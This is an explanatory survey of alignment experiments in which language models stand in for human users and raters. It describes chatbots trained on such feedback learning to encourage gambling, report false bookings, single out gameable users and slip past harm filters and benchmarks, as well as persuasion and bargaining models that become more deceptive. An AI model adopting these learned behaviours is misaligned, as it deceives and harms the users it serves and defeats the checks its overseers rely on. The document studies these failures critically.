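# Using language models to stand in for humans in alignment training experiments

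## What is replaced when a language model plays the human

Chatbot developers train their models partly on feedback from people who talk with the models, rate their answers and flag their mistakes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems do what their developers and users intend, study how this training can go wrong, such as by teaching a model to flatter or mislead the people who rate it. Many of these studies have no human participants. Instead, another language model writes the user's messages, supplies the ratings, or does both. A language model that takes a person's place in an experiment is called a stand-in.

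Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran an experiment of this kind on a therapy chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each conversation, a user described a temptation, such as gambling or overspending, and the chatbot answered. The chatbot was trained to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users to give in to temptation. This is feedback gaming, which means earning good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater instead of doing the task well.

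Language models supplied everything that would normally come from human users, both here and in companion scenarios where the chatbot booked tickets, advised on risky choices or discussed politics.

| What a person does in a live service | What did it in the experiment | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a conversation about a problem | Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a character and a first message | Simulated user |
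| Replies to the chatbot (booking and advice scenarios) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the reply | Simulated user |
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, or GPT-4o-mini in the advice scenario, scored the chatbot's message | Simulated rater |
| Acts on the advice, or ignores it | GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the action was | Simulated target |
| Reads transcripts and looks for harm | GPT-4o-mini scored them | Judge |

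Something similar happened in a commercial product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the shift, so the effect of the clicks alone is unclear.

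### The roles

A simulated user converses with the assistant under study. A simulated rater scores or compares the assistant's outputs, often to produce the training reward. A simulated target stands in for a person whose beliefs or choices another model tries to change. The simulated users in the advice scenario were also targets, because those who took the risky action had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot more highly. A judge, who may be a person or a model, decides whether an answer is correct or a behaviour is acceptable.

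The overseer is the person or system whose judgements developers use to train or approve a model. In the therapy experiment, the simulated rater was the overseer. In some runs, Williams and colleagues added a second overseer, a model that before training removed the conversations it classed as harmful.

A single model can hold several roles. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes that simulators are now used both to write the user's turns and to evaluate the assistant. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) combined these roles in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*. Their simulator first generates a private assessment of the assistant's last answer, including a score from 1 to 5, and then writes the user's next message. Using that score as the reward cut the computation for a training run by more than half compared with calling an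 outside judge.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used one model to play the user and two others to score the finished conversation. Separating these roles makes errors easier to trace. An overly patient simulated user and an overly generous simulated rater distort training in different ways, and when one model plays both roles, it is harder to tell which role caused the problem.

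### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method for training on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions.
2. People compare or rate its outputs, and the developer trains a reward model to predict their ratings.
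3. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In the last step, the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. The reward model usually learns from pairs of answers. If it gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A leads by one point. People take part only in the second step, so even ordinary RLHF optimises the policy against a model of human ratings.

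AI feedback removes people from the second step as well. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model compared two answers using a written principle, and its choices replaced human labels for harmfulness. Lambert describes AI feedback as a default method today, although companies still treat human data as a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human ratings have high noise and low bias, while AI ratings have low noise and high bias. Low noise with high bias is more dangerous for an experimenter, because collecting more ratings averages out noise but does not remove bias, and it is easy to mistake consistent ratings for accurate ones.

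### Building a stand-in

A typical stand-in consists of an off-the-shelf language model and some text. The therapy experiment used three pieces of text.

The persona describes the person the language model is to play. Claude wrote thousands of personas, each with a name, age, occupation, problem, personal history, habits of thought and character traits. One describes a 49-year-old IT manager who has smoked for over 25 years and fears losing his edge at work if he quits.

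The task instruction specifies how the model should behave when playing the human. When the user had to continue the conversation, Williams and colleagues asked the model to respond as a human would and to keep its messages short.

The rating prompt asks what score the user would give the chatbot's latest message, from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, if the model assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to a 9, the reward is 7.8. They then counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They used this method because the models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally, as real users do.

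The rating prompt also included a line about what the user wanted. In the overspending scenario, the line for vulnerable users was that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and the line for other users was the opposite. Because the researchers wrote these preferences into the prompt, their experiment can show what training does when some users reward affirmation, but not how many real users do.

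Prompting is the most common way to build a simulated user, but some researchers fine-tune a model on messages that real people sent to chatbots. This makes the wording more realistic, though the ratings may be as artificial as before. Naous and colleagues trained on logs of real conversations, but those logs did not record what users privately thought of each answer, so they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate the thoughts and scores from the conversations.

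### Three quantities

Suppose a chatbot produces an answer. It has a true value, V: whether the program works, say, or whether the advice is good for the person. A human rater would give it a rating, H. A stand-in gives it a rating, S. If all three use the same scale, the amount by which the stand-in overrates the answer splits into two parts:

S − V = (S − H) + (H − V)

The last bracket is human error, which researchers who study feedback gaming want to understand. The bracket before it is the stand-in's failure to rate as a person would. An experiment without people can measure S, and sometimes V, but it cannot measure the two brackets separately.

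In the booking scenario, the chatbot learned to report a successful booking after the booking tool had failed. That message has low true value. A real customer cannot see the failed request, so H would probably be high at first, and the stand-in's approval is a fair guess at the human reaction. The therapy scenario is harder to interpret. S was high for encouragement to gamble because the prompt had described a user who wanted it, and nobody measured H.

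*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) drew a similar three-way distinction and measured all three quantities on a programming task. The true value was whether a program passed a full set of tests, 34 on average. The human rating came from students who had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. In a pilot study the students had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward was a rule, not a language model, but it also stood in for human raters. The human ratings correlated at 0.59 with the training reward and at only 0.49 with the true value. Two human raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.63.

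The crude rule was a better substitute for the students than a perfect grader would have been, because it missed the same things they did. A stand-in for a human rater needs to make the mistakes humans make. A stronger language model may make fewer of them, which may make it a worse stand-in.

### Why researchers substitute models

The most obvious reason to replace people with a language model is cost. In *AlpacaFarm*, an early framework for simulated feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) put the cost of having a model rate 1,000 outputs at $6, a fiftieth of the cost of using people. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work just to evaluate their models, and paid $3 for each correct judgement on a reading task. Speed is another reason. One stated motive for *Constitutional AI* was to avoid collecting new human labels whenever the training objective changed.

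Training in rounds makes both problems worse. Each round changes the policy, and ratings of the old policy's answers do not cover the new ones. With people, a researcher would have to deploy every version, wait for reactions and retrain. Williams and colleagues judged this very costly. They also considered it ethically doubtful in their settings, because people who struggle with drinking or gambling would have talked to a chatbot that was learning to encourage those habits. Suh and colleagues also give the safety risk of exposing people to undertrained models as one reason to simulate users.

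Unlike a human study, simulation also lets a researcher present the same character twice, once as independent and once as gullible, and compare the chatbot's answers.

Because researchers use language models as stand-ins partly to avoid harming people, they have the least human data to check the stand-ins against in the cases where exposure would do the most harm.

### Level, effect and individual fidelity

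Whether a stand-in is good enough depends on what it has to reproduce. Suppose a researcher compares how often users push back in 100 conversations where the assistant disagreed with them and 100 where it agreed.

| | Pushback when the assistant disagrees | Pushback when it agrees | Overall rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 20% | 20 points |
| Stand-in | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0 points |

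Level fidelity means that a stand-in shows a behaviour about as often as people do. Effect fidelity means that its behaviour changes between conditions about as much as people's does. This stand-in matches people's overall rate exactly, but its behaviour doesn't change between conditions as theirs does. A researcher who used it to test whether disagreement provokes users would wrongly conclude that disagreement has no effect.

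Checking the level within each condition would have exposed the problem, but even that check can mislead when the effect is small. If a stand-in is 5 points too low in one condition and 5 points too high in the other, the error looks tolerable in each, but the difference between the conditions is off by 10 points. An error of the same size and direction in both conditions doesn't affect the difference.

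Real simulators show both patterns. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that people pushed back in 20.5% of their replies when the assistant had challenged their position and in 8.2% when it had endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back in 27.1% of replies in both cases. Another, tested on nearly the same conversations, pushed back far too often in both cases but came much closer to the human difference, with a gap of 8 points compared with 12 for people. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found a similar result in a much larger dataset, from a climate-psychology experiment with 59,508 participants. Across countries, the error in simulated answers correlated at only 0.10 with the error in simulated treatment effects.

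Individual fidelity means that a stand-in predicts what the particular person it plays would say or choose. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) suggest shuffling the predictions among participants to see what individual fidelity adds. Averages and spread stay the same, but each prediction now belongs to the wrong person. In the invented example, suppose a better stand-in pushes back in 30 of the 100 disagreements, as people do. If the real person pushed back in only nine of those 30 conversations, the stand-in has matched the overall rate but identified who pushes back no better than chance, since 30% of 30 is nine.

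Different claims need different kinds of fidelity. Estimating how common manipulation will be among real users requires level fidelity, while comparing two training methods depends mainly on effect fidelity. Studying whether a model singles out vulnerable people requires something closer to individual fidelity, because vulnerable personas must show the same cues that vulnerable people do.

### Why training is harder on a stand-in than a survey

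In a survey, the questions are fixed, so a researcher can ask both the stand-in and people the same questions and compare the results. In a training experiment, the policy generates the answers that the stand-in rates, and training keeps changing those answers in whatever direction raises the ratings. A stand-in that matched people on ordinary answers may therefore fail on new kinds of answers that appear after the researcher checked it.

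A simulated rater's rare flaws matter more in training than they would in a survey. Suppose the rater wrongly gives top marks to 5% of conversations because they contain a certain phrase. In a survey, this would shift the average slightly. But if training imitates the top sixteenth of conversations (6.25%), those conversations can make up four-fifths of the examples, and the next version of the policy will use the phrase more often.

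The simulated user matters as well as the rater, because its replies determine which situations the assistant is trained on. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against a model prompted to play users and another against a model fine-tuned on real users' messages, with the same judges and scoring rubric for both. The first assistant earned higher rewards as training went on, but in a study with 283 participants it won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The second won 58%. The researchers attribute the first assistant's failure to the prompted model's predictable messages, which exposed it to little of the confusing rephrasing, skipped steps and frustration that come with real users.

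## Training experiments run entirely on simulated people

Researchers trained recommender systems on simulated people before they trained chatbots this way. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated five readers of a news feed, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each reader consisted of three probabilities, one each for clicking on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. For the strongly left-wing reader, these started at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A learning algorithm recommended 30 articles in a row and earned a reward for each click.

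The researchers added one rule about influence. Whenever a partisan reader received an article from the opposing side, the reader became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. The rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can deepen polarisation. The algorithm had no access to the rule but learned to exploit it. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their leanings and the second quarter showing them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing readers and did not change the centrist's preferences.

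This supports the conclusion that an algorithm trained on clicks can learn to polarise people if opposing articles push them towards their own side. The simulation could not test whether people respond this way, or how strongly, because the researchers had built the response in. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept this, and write that their experiment contributes less to understanding how the behaviour would appear in a real service.

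The same distinction applies when a language model plays the user, but it is harder to draw because the rule about influence comes partly from the prompts and partly from what the model learned in its own training, rather than from a line of code.

### Four chatbot scenarios

The therapy chatbot described earlier was one of four scenarios that Williams and colleagues built.

- **Therapy:** A user describes a problem, and the chatbot replies once. There are 12 kinds of problem, including gambling, smoking, theft and violence.
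- **Booking:** A user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the failure.
- **Advice:** A user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or skipping medication. After the chatbot's first reply, the simulation decides whether the user goes ahead, and the user then reports back.
- **Politics:** A user with liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views asks a political question.

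Claude wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, enough that the chatbot never trained on the same one twice. To earn high ratings, the chatbot had to learn strategies that worked on new users.

### The training loop

The researchers used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which learns from single outputs labelled good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data, since users of a live service rarely compare two answers to the same message. One round went as follows:

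1. The current chatbot held one conversation from each of 160 opening situations per environment.
2. The simulated rater scored the chatbot's messages. If a conversation had two rated messages, the researchers averaged the scores.
3. The top and bottom sixteenths became the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, ten of each for every 160 conversations. The researchers discarded the rest.
4. One pass of KTO made the chatbot's replies in the first group more probable and those in the second group less probable.
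5. The updated chatbot started the next round.

Training continued until the average score stopped rising. The researchers then examined the version with the highest score, since a developer would probably choose that one.

Manipulative replies have to turn up by chance among the chatbot's ordinary outputs in this loop. They were rare at the start in every scenario except advice, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through safety training. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, probably because ranking rewards small differences. A reply that is slightly more indulgent than the others gets a thumbs-up, and the next round starts from a slightly more indulgent chatbot.

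The result holds for more than one algorithm and model. An earlier version of the loop, which only trained the model to imitate the best conversations, led to similar behaviour, though more slowly and less reliably. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training.

### What the chatbots learned

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medication from work to sell for gambling money. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and suggested watching the inventory so nobody would notice.

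Besides reporting false bookings, the booking chatbot learned to avoid admitting that the tool had failed by carrying on as if it had never tried to book, or by questioning whether the user should travel at all. The advice chatbot left out the risks of whatever the user was considering, and more users went ahead. The political chatbot tended to agree with users before training, and afterwards it endorsed even their most extreme views.

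Some of this carried over to other scenarios. The chatbot trained only on advice also learned to give false reports of successful bookings.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained therapy chatbot write out private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to the user's notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. This reasoning is weaker evidence than the chatbot's behaviour, because the researchers used what they call a very extreme prompt, which asked the model to keep questioning its own motives, and because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

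### Targeting a small minority

In the first experiments, every simulated user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The researchers considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value hard truths. They therefore mixed gameable users with ordinary ones, who gave low ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and behaved appropriately with the rest.

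Suppose, for example, that ordinary users on average rate honest replies 0.8 and harmful ones 0.1, while gameable users on average rate honest replies 0.3 and harmful ones 0.9.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Ordinary users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

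Targeting gameable users beats honesty by 0.02 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.012. The gain shrinks as gameable users become rarer, but it stays positive as long as some exist. A chatbot that could not tell which users were gameable would have to treat everyone alike, and harming everyone would beat honesty only if more than about 54% of users were gameable.

A gain of 0.012 in the overall average can still matter because training doesn't act only on that average. Among gameable users, a harmful reply scores 0.6 higher than an honest one. Selecting the extremes also gives these users more weight. The researchers' pseudocode ranks all conversations together, so if harmful replies to gameable users score highest, this 2% of conversations can fill almost a third of the places in the top sixteenth.

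The chatbot has to recognise these users to target them. In the main experiment, it saw notes on each user's character, and Claude had given gameable users traits such as a tendency to follow the chatbot's suggestions without question. The researchers worried that this made recognition too easy, so they tried other cues with an even mix of gameable and ordinary users. When they removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the chatbot struggled to distinguish the groups after one message but could do so after two. When the only difference was whether a user liked red or blue, it learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target gameable users in the original version.

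### Filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues expected that a second model would be able to catch most of this. An outside reader can easily see that encouraging a gambler is harmful, whatever rating the gambler gives. They had GPT-4o-mini review the conversations before training and tried four versions of the filter:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful;
- the same task with a long list of principles;
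- a harm rating from 1 to 5, discarding anything above 2;
- the general question again, but with the flagged conversations used as bad examples instead of discarded.

The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking scenario, filtering stopped the chatbot from inventing successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions stated that the user could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics scenarios, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

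The researchers also tried mixing standard safety data into each round. Even at 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy scenario. But it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety benchmarks, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

Training often left scores on those benchmarks unchanged, even when all users were gameable. One benchmark checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. Another checks whether its feedback on a poem or argument becomes warmer when the user says they like the work, and a third measures toxic language in sentence completions. With 2% gameable users, the trained therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. This makes sense, because none of the benchmark questions resembles a dependent user asking for permission to gamble.

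Reading real conversations would work better, but the sample has to be reasonably large. If 2% of users are gameable, there is a 13% chance that 100 randomly chosen conversations include none of theirs.

### How far the prompts built in the outcome

The appendix to the study prints the prompts, which makes it possible to separate what the researchers specified from what the chatbot learned.

| Scenario | What the researchers specified | What the chatbot learned |
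|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Gameable users want approval for the habit, and ordinary users want the opposite | To encourage the habit despite its safety training, and to tell the groups apart |
| Booking | The user dislikes errors and cannot see them | To invent bookings or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Users who take the risk have a good experience | To leave out the dangers, so that more users take the risk |
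| Politics | The user prefers answers that match their ideology | To endorse even extreme views |

In the therapy and politics scenarios, the prompts determined which replies would earn high ratings, so it isn't surprising that training made those replies more common. Three other results are more informative because no prompt specified them: safety training failed within a few rounds, the chatbot singled out 2% of users, and harmful behaviour persisted despite the filters.

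The advice scenario assumes that the risky choice turns out well for the user, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A chatbot that promoted such choices was responding correctly to the simulated consequences.

The booking scenario assumes the least. The rating prompt says only that "the user doesn't like errors", which is true of most customers, and no prompt asked for a false report. But the chatbot's own instructions pointed towards concealment. They made a great user experience the main goal, asked the chatbot to handle errors gracefully, and added that "if you don't mention the error, the user will not know". The untrained chatbot had the same instructions and behaved well in almost all cases, so the instructions alone do not explain the change. They may, however, have made concealment easier for the chatbot to discover.

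The rating prompts for therapy and advice also state that the user "hates responses that refuse to engage with them". Models with safety training often refuse risky requests, so this line penalises one of their usual safe replies. Giving the rater only the persona, with no line about what the user wants or hates, would better test whether the rater itself favours harmful replies.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

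El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, specified less about what their audiences wanted. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models worked from real Amazon product descriptions, biographies of congressional candidates and news articles, and were instructed to stay faithful to them.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people, who each gave their thoughts on the messages and chose one. The prompts asked GPT-4o-mini to choose as each character would, without saying what kind of message that character liked. The characters came from a dataset of profiles, and the two printed examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

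The researchers compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it wrote before that message. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages. The researchers hoped these comments would carry more information than the choice alone.

The results for text feedback, which won more votes on average, are below. An untrained model competing against itself would win 50% of votes.

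| Task | Model | Votes won against the untrained model | Share of messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9%; invented figures: 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0%; invented figures: 5.1% → 6.4% |
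| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misbehaviour rose in nine of the ten comparisons, but most of the increases were small. The paper mainly reports relative changes, which look larger. For example, it reports the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% as 188.6%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different runs. The training method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The sales figure comes from a 56.3% win rate in head-to-head choices, so it does not mean a shop would sell 6.3% more.

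GPT-4o identified the problems, and its labels were fairly reliable. Human annotators agreed with it on 18 of 20 examples for four of the five measures, and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement. The definitions are narrow, though. In the paper, disinformation means only a number or quantitative claim that does not appear in the source.

The sales result for Llama is especially weak. In three repeated measurements, the untrained model's misrepresentation rate was 1.8%, 2.5% and 2.5%, and the trained model's was 2.7%, 2.5% and 2.5%. Even if the average increase of about 0.3 pitches per hundred is real, it cannot explain the 5.9-point rise in the share of votes won. Most of that improvement must have come from something else in the writing.

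This matters for the paper's one check against people, which used the same model and task. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated customers' 55.9%. The calculated statistical significance is somewhat overstated because it treats repeated answers from the same person as independent. The agreement is still encouraging evidence that the simulated customers favoured writing that people also favour. It isn't evidence that people reward deception, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation.

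The simulated customers also could not check the pitches' claims. They saw two pitches and had to buy one of the products. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented information, which might reduce the problem.

The harms that came with training depended partly on the choice of stand-in. In a second set of runs, the researchers replaced the character biographies with five facts about each person: age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training made the messages more persuasive to the simulated audience, with an average gain at least as large as before. Populist language and misrepresentation still rose, by an average of 19% and 18% in relative terms. But the average rise in invented election figures fell from 25% to zero, and unsafe encouragement fell by 6% instead of rising by 22%.

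### Later training studies

Studies from 2026 extend the design to rewards that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a private price limit, and its reward was the difference between that limit and the agreed price. After training on this reward, Qwen3-8B got better deals and was less honest about its limit, according to a GPT-5.2 judge. Training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced their combined gains.

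The researchers calculated this reward from the price, so no simulated rater could distort it. But the price still depended on how the simulated opponent responded, and language models bargain strangely. In tests of five untrained models, the side that did not know the other's limit got the better deal, which is the opposite of what game theory predicts. The uninformed side made bolder opening offers, while the informed side's misleading claims did not help it. Dishonest tactics that get a better price from a model like this may not work on a person.

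Two other studies report similar drifts. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) trained agents with repeated rounds of KTO in a simplified New York, where some agents tried to talk others into taking routes lined with billboards. The agents learned limited deception and selective trust but remained very easy to persuade. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents in a simulated bidding contest became more deceptive under competitive pressure without being told to deceive. The targets in both studies were other models, so the results show what works on models, not necessarily on people.

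A fourth study, *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), trained a model on 20 harmful requests that the model initially refused or answered safely. In self-distillation, one copy of a model is given a request plus some extra text, and a second copy learns to make the same word-by-word predictions without the extra text. The second copy then replaces the first, and the process repeats. Here the extra text came from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals and give generally positive feedback. The model's rate of compliance with harmful test requests still rose from 31% to as much as 64%.

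The training procedure itself reduced refusals, so this effect cannot be explained by the user's preferences. When the researchers replaced the simulated user with the single word "Excellent", compliance reached 97%, and the irrelevant sentence "I like Owls" also caused a large increase. A study of simulated feedback therefore needs a control in which the feedback carries no relevant information. Otherwise, researchers may attribute to the users an effect that the algorithm would have produced anyway. Williams and colleagues have a partial control of this kind. Their therapy chatbot stayed well behaved with ordinary users in the same run in which it learned to harm gameable ones, so repeated training alone does not explain the harm.

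### Whether a small minority is enough

Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback that rewards harmful behaviour, without claiming that their simulated users are typical. They consider such feedback plausible because people like validation, judge advice before seeing its consequences and cannot see everything a chatbot does, and because some may reward harmful behaviour on purpose. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study, which included human evaluators.

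This is a good answer to the objection that most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to gamble. It requires a much weaker empirical premise, but three things still have to be true of real users.

Some of them must give such feedback, and there is indirect evidence that they do, or at least that real feedback can have the same effect. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, describes models trained to predict users' thumbs-up clicks. Users tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly goodbyes are common, so the models learned to predict more clicks for flattering replies. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using these predictions as a direct training target. Feedback can therefore reward flattery even if no user clicked because of it. However, rewarding a warm goodbye is very different from rewarding encouragement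 to use drugs.

Conversation length may be an equally risky signal. In the real chat logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. A developer who rewarded length could reinforce both kinds of message. But these are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may both prompt such messages and keep talking.

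The chatbot must also be able to recognise gameable users, and the 2% result is least secure on this point. In the invented example, wrongly treating an ordinary user as gameable lowers the rating by 0.7, and ordinary users are 49 times as common. Even if the chatbot recognises every gameable user, targeting them raises its average rating only if it misjudges fewer than about 1.7% of ordinary users.

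One follow-up experiment shows how demanding this is. When both groups started with identical messages and the chatbot could tell them apart only from the conversation, it acted harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of ordinary ones. With an even mix of users and the ratings from the example, a chatbot with those rates would still score 0.155 higher than an honest one. With 2% gameable users, it would score 0.128 lower. The chatbot might respond by becoming more selective or by giving up on targeting, and Williams and colleagues expected the rates to change with the mix. But they tested rare gameable users only with clear cues, and unclear cues only when gameable users were common. They did not test rare gameable users with unclear cues, the most likely combination in a real service.

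Finally, these users' ratings must carry enough weight in training. In the simulation, every conversation received a score, and the conversations with the most extreme scores became the training data. In a real service, only some users rate conversations, and nobody knows whether vulnerable people do so more or less often than others. Developers may also combine ratings with other signals or train a reward model on them first. A reward model that isn't given notes about the user could reward a chatbot for treating gameable and ordinary users differently only if it could tell them apart from the conversation alone.

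## Models trained on simulated feedback and then tested on people

El and Zou's sales experiment ended with 38 people choosing between pitches. Other researchers have centered their studies on human tests like this, training a model on simulated feedback and then having people judge its output. This shows whether a strategy that works on stand-ins also works on people, without asking anyone to talk to a model that is still being trained.

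### AlpacaFarm and its noisy raters

An early test of this kind came from AlpacaFarm, which Dubois and colleagues built in 2023 so that researchers could compare RLHF methods without paying for new human ratings each time. They intended researchers to try out methods on simulated feedback, then use the best method to train the final model on human feedback. This works only if the methods rank in the same order with simulated raters as with human ones.

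Each simulated rater read an instruction and two answers and chose the better answer. Of the 13 raters, five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format, number of worked examples and number of pairs to rate at once. The researchers instructed one GPT-4 rater to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. During training, they also replaced half of the choices with coin flips, which reverses a quarter of the choices on average.

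The coin flips were added because GPT-4's ratings were far too consistent. When one rating was compared with the majority of three others from the same source, people disagreed 35% of the time and a single GPT-4 rater only 10%. The pool disagreed 26% of the time without the coin flips and 43% with them. Even without the coin flips, the raters agreed well with people. The pool matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a further crowdworker and 68% for one GPT-4 prompt.

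Consistency matters because of over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward model score keeps rising while the quality it should measure gets worse. AlpacaFarm measured quality by win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the policy's answer to one from text-davinci-003. With human raters, win rates rose and then fell as the policy's reward increased, and the noisy pool reproduced this pattern. With a single GPT-4 rater, win rates never fell, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. People also preferred PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to a simple method that generates 1,024 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With the GPT-4 rater, the simple method looked much better than PPO.

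Noise has this effect because it weakens the reward model. A rater who would choose answer A 90% of the time chooses it only 70% of the time if coin flips replace half of the choices. A reward model trained on 10,000 such comparisons makes more mistakes, and the policy learns to exploit them. In a follow-up experiment, the coin flips mattered more than the variety of raters. A single GPT-4 rater with coin flips produced a decline, while thirteen varied raters without them did not.

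Dubois and colleagues tried four noise levels and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. The match with human raters is therefore partly a fit to the known result, which makes it weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. This kind of over-optimisation also differs from feedback gaming, because it occurs when the reward model fails to predict what its raters like, not when the raters like something they shouldn't. Adding random noise to a rater's choices makes the rater unreliable but no easier to flatter or deceive.

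### Ranking methods and training models

To test the rankings, the researchers trained models on simulated feedback and had simulated raters judge them, then did the same with human feedback and human raters.

| Method | Win rate, all simulated | Win rate, all human |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained only on example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Imitate the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
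| Imitate the highest-reward answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Keep the best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

The order is the same in both columns. Across all the systems tested, the rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA, which are easy to rank. For only the models the researchers trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

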